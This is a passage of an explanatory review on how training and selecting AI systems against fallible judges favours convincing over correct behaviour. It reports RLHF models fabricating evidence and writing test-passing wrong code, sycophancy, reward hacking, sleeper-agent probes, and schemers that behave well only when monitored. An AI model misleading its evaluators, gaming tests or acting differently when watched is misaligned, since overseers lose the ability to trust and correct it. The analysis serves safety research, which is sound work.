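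Another reply is that training on many kinds of task gives a system more practice at working out what the grader wants. That skill helps with nearly every task, while adding a neat checklist helps with only some. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this. On each attempt, the system either reasons about the reward or uses skills specific to the task. When an attempt succeeds, the system uses that approach more often, and what it learns on one task partly carries over to similar ones. In the simulations, reasoning about the reward took over once there were enough different tasks, and it needed more variety if it was rarer at the start.

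However, the model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also leaves out the extra computation this reasoning takes. Its author offers it as a source of hypotheses for experiments with real language models.

The variety of scoring methods may matter as much as the variety of tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers might use only a few kinds of reward, such as a single reward model and some test cases. A system could then get the highest score by learning one habit for each kind, and a general aim would add little.

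### Human-like goals and docile goals

Choosing systems because they seem intelligent has so far looked harmful, but one could hope that it also favours human-like or docile goals. People tend to see intelligence in machines that resemble them, and they prefer machines that are pleasant and obliging.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could in principle want only to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone is no evidence that a system has human-like goals. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and some goals may still be much more likely than others. Language models learn from human writing, which could easily make human-like goals more common among them. The resemblance would then come mostly from pretraining, and choosing the system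 that seems most intelligent might add little to it.

Human-like goals also include wanting to look good. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes something like a drive for approval to both people and today's language models, and describes a disagreement over whether powerful future systems will have it. A system with that drive might bluff for much the same reason as a student in an oral exam, so its behaviour would be fairly familiar. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the less human-like a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.

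The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will make AI systems selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument before criticising it. Natural selection requires individuals whose differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring that inherit those differences. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets these conditions, because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some of their features. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or brings favours in return. Hendrycks doubts those circumstances will hold for advanced AI.

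Boudry and Friederich reply that these are only minimum conditions, and that a process can resemble natural selection more or less closely. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They also borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think this is more like domestication, in which breeders can choose animals for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. Competition between systems doesn't have to produce aggressive ones if people are choosing for something else. But they agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous if superintelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

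Domestication is a good answer to the claim that competition must make AI systems selfish, but it doesn't deal with the problem of systems that aim at seeming right. Breeders can select only for what they notice. People who bred dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that have trouble breathing. Developers who want docile systems may keep some that only seem docile, for the same reason that the judges in the worked example approve some bluffs.

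Even real docility could make a system less truthful if the system learns to avoid contradicting people. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that users would trust it more for not contradicting them.

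## Does training on human approval produce systems that convince rather than perform?

The judges in the worked example looked at every piece of work themselves, but in RLHF a reward model replaces human judges during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three scores. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct. The human reward is the score a person with limited time would give it. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, and is the only one of the three that developers optimise directly.

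If training produces answers that the reward model overrates but people don't, developers can catch the problem by reading a few of them. Reading won't help when people overrate the answers too, because developers will make the same mistake. The reward model's own mistakes are easier to measure, since researchers can study them without paying anyone to read answers.

### Pushing a reward model too far

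In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both that model and the large one.

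Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that the optimised model gives. InstructGPT's training penalised the same quantity, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it works out as log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance *d* in their formulas is the square root of the KL divergence:

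best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

*R* is the gain in the large reward model's score, and the researchers estimated the constants *a* and *b* from their results. Roughly, a large *a* means that quality rises quickly at first, and a large *b* means that the smaller reward model's mistakes soon outweigh the gains.

With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, choosing among about 150 answers would give the best results, and choosing among 24 million would be no better, on average, than taking the model's first answer. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

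The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models held up better under optimisation, as did those trained on more data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought hardly any improvement. The KL penalty slowed the language model's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without the penalty, so it worked much like stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

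Random error in the reward model can't explain why the true score eventually falls. If the reward model's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of any gain in the score that is real is:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data.

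Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

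More human feedback helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, this relationship implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm, which fitted some of the results almost as well, would imply a larger increase, but returns would still diminish quickly. According to the theory, the KL divergence at which developers stop optimizing should grow in proportion to log M.

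All these experiments treat another model's scores as the truth. If that model overrated confident mistakes, its scores would keep rising as the mistakes accumulated, and the curve would look like success. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Human raters can choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and an experiment without human raters can't measure how much that matters.

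### Testing the effect on people

Wen and colleagues did use human evaluators, on two tasks where answers could be checked automatically. In one, from the QuALITY dataset, the model was given a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

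The researchers fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters each on examples, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those tests predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

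The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience of close reading and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

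| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

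Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a different mix of questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. Nor does the gullibility of a few people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

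The judges' skill fell during training here, whereas the worked example in the previous section treated it as fixed. The programming evaluators approved about 30% of wrong programs before reinforcement learning and 48% afterwards. A developer who measured the judges' skill at the start would have underestimated how much bluffing could increase the system's reward by the end.

### How the wrong answers won approval

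Both versions of the reading model made up evidence for wrong answers. The earlier version's evidence was often nonsense, or its argument switched from one answer to the other. The trained version gave consistent arguments and picked out passages that seemed to support its answer. On a question about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

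The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests evaluators made up, although those tests weren't used in its training. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, which the trained model was good at passing. This behavior could be habits that scored well in training as easily as deliberate deception.

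Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the substitute rewards. The reading model's arguments remained weak, since only its choice of answer earned reward, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In these experiments, whether reinforcement learning made a model much more convincing depended on what the researchers rewarded.

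Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Other researchers had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their probe was based on the difference in the model's activity when it answered yes and when it answered no to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. It scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On Wen and colleagues' model, even an improved version did little better than guessing.

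The result may mean that misleading behaviour is harder to detect when it emerges by itself than when it is planted, or that there was no deception to find. The sleeper agent had learned to behave differently after a trigger, which probably leaves a distinct trace in its activity. A model that writes a faulty program without representing the fault would have no comparable trace. The result is a good reason not to trust a detector tested only on planted deception, but it doesn't show whether the trained model represented its answers as wrong.

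### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they reran the code for the reading task, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' model already chose B for 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning.

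The code turned out to cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the answers and the argument. In the terms of the worked example, the system could solve very few of its tasks, and the judge used in training had almost no way to catch a bluff, so it could only reward arguments for being persuasive.

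The critics then repeated the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that the original set-up prevented the model from learning to be right, but weaker evidence about what made it learn to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of a rising training score and falling accuracy did not return. Something about the older model or the other changes must therefore have mattered as well as the missing text. They also didn't repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how convincing their retrained model's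 remaining mistakes would have been.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming model learned from two easy tests rather than from a reward model trained on human ratings. The best-supported part of the experiment therefore concerns a weak automatic check that resembles what people do.

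Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say many companies cut off long texts because they can't afford to train on them. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned this, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help.

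The reply has a point about hard tasks, because someone reviewing a 300-page technical report may be little better informed than a reward model that never saw the story. But the original paper presented its results as what ordinary RLHF does, and the replication makes that hard to defend. A safer conclusion is that when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the system is unlikely to find the right ones, training makes the system more convincing without making it more correct.

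Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish between paid raters and ordinary users, and think training on users' reactions has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up clicks in training, fits that description.

### Sycophancy before and after RLHF

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy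 fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's training data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict which one the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being chosen, and no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6%.

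Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of optimising harder for raters' preferences, using the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, whereas every kind should have increased if raters' preferences were the main cause. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

Other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning isn't the only source of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models were about as sycophantic before reinforcement learning as after it, perhaps because people who talk to each other online often share views. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Google's PaLM was sycophantic straight after pretraining and became more so with supervised fine-tuning alone. On one of Perez and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's pretrained models weren't sycophantic. Two later OpenAI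 models were, but only one of them had been through reinforcement learning.

So RLHF isn't necessary for sycophancy, and its effect varies from model to model. But these are old models, and results from newer ones are harder to interpret. Since about 2023, pretraining data has contained many conversations with chatbots that developers had already trained on human ratings. A new model could pick up sycophancy from those conversations before anyone rates its own answers, and comparing the model before and after RLHF would miss that influence.

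Agreeing with users isn't always a fault, since they are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account in three sets of human preferences. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

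| Users' claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, people only mildly prefer answers that agree, and much of that preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that supported mistaken views about morals or relationships. Community Alignment, which asked people in five countries to compare answers as part of a study of their values, shows a slight preference the other way. The preference for flattery evidently varies between settings, but the three projects differed in whom they asked, what they asked and which answers they showed, so it isn't clear why.

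Even warranted agreement could do some harm in training. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn that agreeing is good in general, and then reward agreement when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers check their data for this and rebalance it before training.

Some sycophancy doesn't come from training on ratings. When the same researchers left 14 models unchanged but put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average.

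### Better-equipped judges

If judges approve bad answers because they can't check them, giving them more information should help. The failed replication is encouraging because training produced more correct answers once the reward model and the language model could both read the story, even though the reward model had no answer key and had learned from general Chatbot Arena votes. The story was easy to supply, but judging a medical recommendation or a large piece of software may require information that nobody has yet.

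Changing a judge's instructions can also help. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic by adding a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave more truthful answers than with the original. The sycophancy therefore came partly from how the researchers used the reward model, and they could reduce it without collecting new ratings.

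But instructions can also make a judge worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained small Llama models with judges told either to emphasise one of these values or to play it down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the judges that emphasised the values. The effect is modest, and the values were chosen with it in mind. Values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a developer could easily write "be supportive" into a scoring guide without expecting it to reward agreement with false claims.

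Another approach is to have AI systems help the human judges. A model can write a critique that points out errors, suggest tests for a program or break a large task into parts that are easier to check. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Results have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The debate format or the debaters' skill may explain the difference.

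Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted judging hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A judge who copes well with ordinary mistakes may do badly with mistakes that training has selected because they get past judges. The evaluators in their own study became worse at the same task even though their ability hadn't changed. A convincing test of critiques or debate would train a system against the assisted judges and then measure whether the judges still caught as many of its errors.

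Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that better raters will be enough. They argue that once AI systems work beyond the raters' expertise, RLHF "rewards the appearance of competence", because raters fall back on fluency, confidence and length. They offer arguments rather than new data, and the replication suggests they are too pessimistic about cases where the judge has access to the evidence. They propose scoring advice by what happens afterwards, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers.

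Outcomes are slow to arrive and affected by luck, but it is much harder for a system to score well on them through persuasion alone. Scoring on outcomes can also reward a different kind of dishonesty. If patients are more likely to finish a treatment after hearing that it works better than it does, a system scored on recovery is rewarded for exaggerating. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require a system to be honest, whatever the effect on its score.

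## Is choosing among finished models different from training on the same test?

A developer can also use a flawed test to choose among finished models. The judges may be just as easy to fool as in training, but they can pick only from the models they are given.

### Picking one model out of 25

Suppose each of 25 candidates gets a score equal to its true quality plus its appeal to the judges. Appeal covers confidence, length, flattery and anything else that raises a score without improving the work. Quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

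The total score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.8 above average. Quality and appeal contribute equally to the differences between candidates, so the winner gains about 1.4 in each. More generally, with σ_Q and σ_A as the two standard deviations:

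winner's expected gain in quality = 1.97 · σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_A²)

If appeal has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 4.4 above average, but only 0.9 of that is quality and 3.5 is appeal. About one time in six, the winner's true quality is below average. With perfect judges, the developer would have gained 1.97 in quality.

Selection with poor judges is therefore still better than picking at random if quality and appeal are independent. But if the more appealing models tend to be worse, for instance because they skip checks that would have revealed mistakes, selection can be worse than picking at random. When appeal has a standard deviation of 2, the winner's expected quality is below average if the correlation between quality and appeal is below −0.5.

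Training on the same scores can go much further than selection because it builds on each small gain, and it can produce a combination of traits that none of the 25 candidates came close to. A developer relying on selection alone would need to build about a million candidates to find a trait that only one in a million has.

### Holding a test back

In 2025 an AI safety researcher argued that this difference matters a lot when a test is meant to catch bad goals. Suppose only one in ten of a company's training recipes produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. The company has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The company trains a model with a recipe chosen at random, discards the model if it fails, and tries again until one passes.

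Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. 9 of the 90 misaligned models also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so choosing a model that passes raises the chance that it is aligned from 10% to 50%. On average, the company has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

Now suppose the company also penalizes models during training for failing the test. If a small change in parameters can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes, training may well produce that change before it produces better goals. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. The 50% can be calculated from the assumptions, but the researcher acknowledged that the 10% is a guess about where training would lead.

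He compared this to wanting to give a fortune to someone who speaks French, and testing people by having them translate one sentence. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate it, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, people who don't speak French will look up the answer.

He also conceded that holding back a weak test achieves little. If only 1% of recipes work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Five tests of that strength would together raise it to about 24%, provided that their errors were independent.

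### Recipes with the same flaws

The calculation assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently, but a company's recipes usually come from the same people, data and ideas. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If one model has already failed, a pass raises the chance only to 10%, and a pass after two failures raises it only to about 1%. A company that kept training models until one passed would end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without testing.

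The researcher replied that discarding failures helps only if some recipes work and others don't. He thinks this is likely even if alignment is easy, since it would be surprising if every recipe worked. Whether one recipe works is presumably partly correlated with whether others do, so a long run of failures should make a company less confident in the model that finally passes.

Companies also use test results to decide which recipe to try next. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers examine a model with many different methods during fine-tuning and, if they see a warning sign, look for the cause, go back to an earlier point and train again. It acknowledges that each round applies some selection pressure against the tests. It suggests that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but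 that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a misaligned model through.

The number of tests matters a great deal. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, which passes each test 10% of the time. With two independent tests, the chance that at least one model in ten attempts passes both is nearly 10%. With six, the chance that at least one passes them all is only about 0.5%, even after 5,000 attempts. Tests that share a blind spot would do much worse, and it is difficult to know beforehand which tests share one.

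The changes developers make after a failed test also matter. Anthropic recommends treating the cause rather than hiding the first symptoms, for example by redesigning a reward that a model can game or removing badly labelled data. After tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed reward hacking on programming tasks, Anthropic adjusted its fine-tuning and partly fixed the problem. Repairing a faulty reward should help even if nobody runs the test again, whereas trying one small variation after another until the warning disappears is closer to a slow form of training on the test.

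### Tests that are better used in training

Another reply to the argument is that training on a test may produce more aligned models in the first place. The odds of alignment after a pass are:

odds after a pass = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test

In the original example, this is 9 × 1/9, which gives even odds. Training on the test will probably reduce the ratio in brackets, perhaps to 1, in which case the company learns nothing from a pass. But if that training also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the company would be better off training on the test than holding it back.

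This is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the right behaviour, provided the values it learns then tend to last. It is less plausible when dishonest models can pass the test more easily than honest ones. For example, a test that rewards a model for admitting few mistakes favours a model that never admits any.

The cost of training can also affect whether a company trains on a test or saves it for choosing among finished models. A company that spends billions of dollars on each model may not be able to discard four or five for every one it keeps. If it can afford only one attempt, it benefits less from a test that detects failure and more from anything that makes success more likely.

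Developers with several tests could train on some and keep the others for checking, but this works only if the two groups have different weaknesses. One proposed experiment would train a model against a single method of detecting misbehaviour, then measure how much worse the other methods had become at catching what remained. The heavy user of Claude whose impressions Redwood Research published may have seen a similar problem. When his system of AI agents ran its own reviews to decide what to work on, separate reviewers also seemed to become somewhat worse at judging the project. No parameters changed, so if he is right, repeated selection against one reviewer can make another less reliable, even without selection against the second.

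### Selection over many generations

A single choice among 25 models has a limited effect, but developers often build new models from the ones they keep. Suppose the winner becomes the parent of 25 variants, which differ from one another as much as the original candidates did but otherwise inherit their parent's traits. Ten rounds of this would raise quality and appeal ten times as much as one round. A single choice among 250 models, the same total number, would raise them only about 1.4 times as much. Real variants probably differ less than this, but repeated selection is still much closer to training than a single choice is.

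Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled a population of this sort. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and an "alignment signal", which determines how well it does on an alignment test. The correlation between the two is ρ. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative. If both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

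1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

That is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score *F* is a weighted average of those beliefs' signals. The chance that a model becomes a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), so a larger β means stronger selection. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

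In the simplest version, offspring were exact copies of their parents. The final share of deceptive beliefs was about 35% when ρ was 0 and zero when ρ was 1. Changing the strength of selection, β, hardly affected the final share, which stayed between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle faster, because without new variation there were soon no differences left to select among.

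Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive group had the same average signal as the benign group but a negative average value. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because some beliefs from the neutral group would also have had a positive signal and a negative value.

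The next experiment added mutation, which randomly swapped some of the offspring's beliefs for others. Under strong selection (β = 15), the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. The models' true value didn't improve. With mutation, stronger selection raised test scores but slightly lowered the true value, from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection.

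Eicher also tried several countermeasures:

| Change from the baseline | Deceptive share of beliefs | True value | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | Not reported | −0.060 | No clear change |
| Evaluators that get better at detecting true value | −4.4 points | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.101 |
| Both of these, plus mutation | −8.7 points | +0.122 | No clear change |

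Eicher claims in the paper's conclusion that the combination also improved test scores, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.554). Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were needed.

The simulation's results depend heavily on its assumptions. The test can't separate the benign group from the deceptive one on average, because Eicher gave them the same average signal. The simulation doesn't penalize models for the harm they do, whereas a real company would often withdraw a model that caused obvious damage. The beliefs are also independent and mostly fixed, which drastically simplifies what a language model learns. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how common deceptive traits will be in real systems. They do show that such traits can spread without any model intending to deceive, and that strong selection becomes much more powerful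 once each generation brings new variation.

### Choosing recipes by how their models behave in use

Eicher's models faced one kind of test, but real models face at least two. Developers train them on rewards and also judge the training recipe by how the finished model behaves with users. Redwood Research argues that this combination could favour a worrying kind of model.

Suppose training sometimes rewards gaming, such as exploiting a faulty test to make a program look finished. A model that never does this misses some reward, so training selects against it. A model that does it everywhere scores well in training, but users complain and the developers change the training method. A model that games its training but behaves well in use earns the reward and avoids the complaints.

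Such a model may have learned habits that depend on details of the training tasks that are absent from users' requests. But the same pattern also fits a schemer, a system that has a long-term aim and behaves well in training to protect that aim. In either case, developers may keep a training method whose models behave well only where they are monitored.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how a held-out test could change which motives are most successful. Suppose developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that mainly wants reward accepts, and the developers try to remove that tendency before release. A model that mainly wants to remain in use refuses. Wanting reward would have been as successful as any other motive if the developers had relied on training rewards alone, but the test makes wanting to remain in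 use more successful, although it may be no safer.

No one knows how often any of this happens. The argument holds only if models can distinguish training from use, at least by habit, and training rewards gaming. An honest model would pass the developers' second check just as easily, so fixing the faulty rewards would remove most of the two-faced model's advantage. Developers can also try inoculation prompting, where they explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions so that the model treats it as something it was told to do rather than a general habit. Redwood Research thinks this might reduce the danger significantly, though with some drawbacks.

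Selecting for good test results sometimes doesn't improve them. According to the same Redwood Research essay, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still reward hacked on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. The author guesses that Anthropic had been trying to lower this rate.

### Lessons from reused test sets

In ordinary machine learning, repeated selection on the same test has caused less trouble than many researchers feared. For years, researchers kept whichever methods did best on the same test pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But models' gains on the old pictures came with even larger gains on the new ones. If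 years of selection had mainly favoured models that happened to suit the old pictures, the gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell just because the new pictures were slightly harder.

Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the data, but the final ranking depended on another part that was used only once. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

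These results support the view that selection does less harm than training, but they apply only partly to tests of goals. Both studies checked models on fresh examples of the same kind, which can detect a score raised by luck but not one raised by appeal to the judges. In the example with 25 candidates, if the second part of each score were luck with particular questions, the winner's expected score would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 on new questions. If it were appeal, the winner would score about 2.8 again, because new judges with the same tastes would make the same mistakes. A developer who ran only this check would then wrongly conclude that selection had done no harm.

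Luck could be a bigger problem for tests of goals than for tests of picture classifiers, because tests of goals may be much smaller. Suppose 25 models are equally good and each behaves well in 80% of cases. On a test with 50 scenarios, the highest-scoring one would appear to behave well about 91% of the time. On a test with 50,000 items, roughly the number of pictures researchers use to test ImageNet models, the top score would be only about a third of a percentage point above 80%. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which picture classifiers can't do.

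A test can also mislead developers if it leaves out the cases they most care about. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from a model's training data, gives a small example. The researchers compared several statistical methods on data from weak language models, although they wanted predictions about stronger ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the more flexible methods scored up to 0.95 on the weak models, and a simple linear one scored 0.92. On the stronger models, the simple method did slightly better, scoring 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible ones.

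If the researchers had picked the method that scored highest on the weak models, they would have chosen the wrong one, even without training anything on the test. They avoided this by leaving out one language model at a time and checking how well each method predicted the omitted model from the others, which was closer to the real task.

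## What have leaderboards, user ratings and publicity selected for in practice?

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, provides the best-documented case of companies choosing among many finished models. It began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

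### From votes to a ranking

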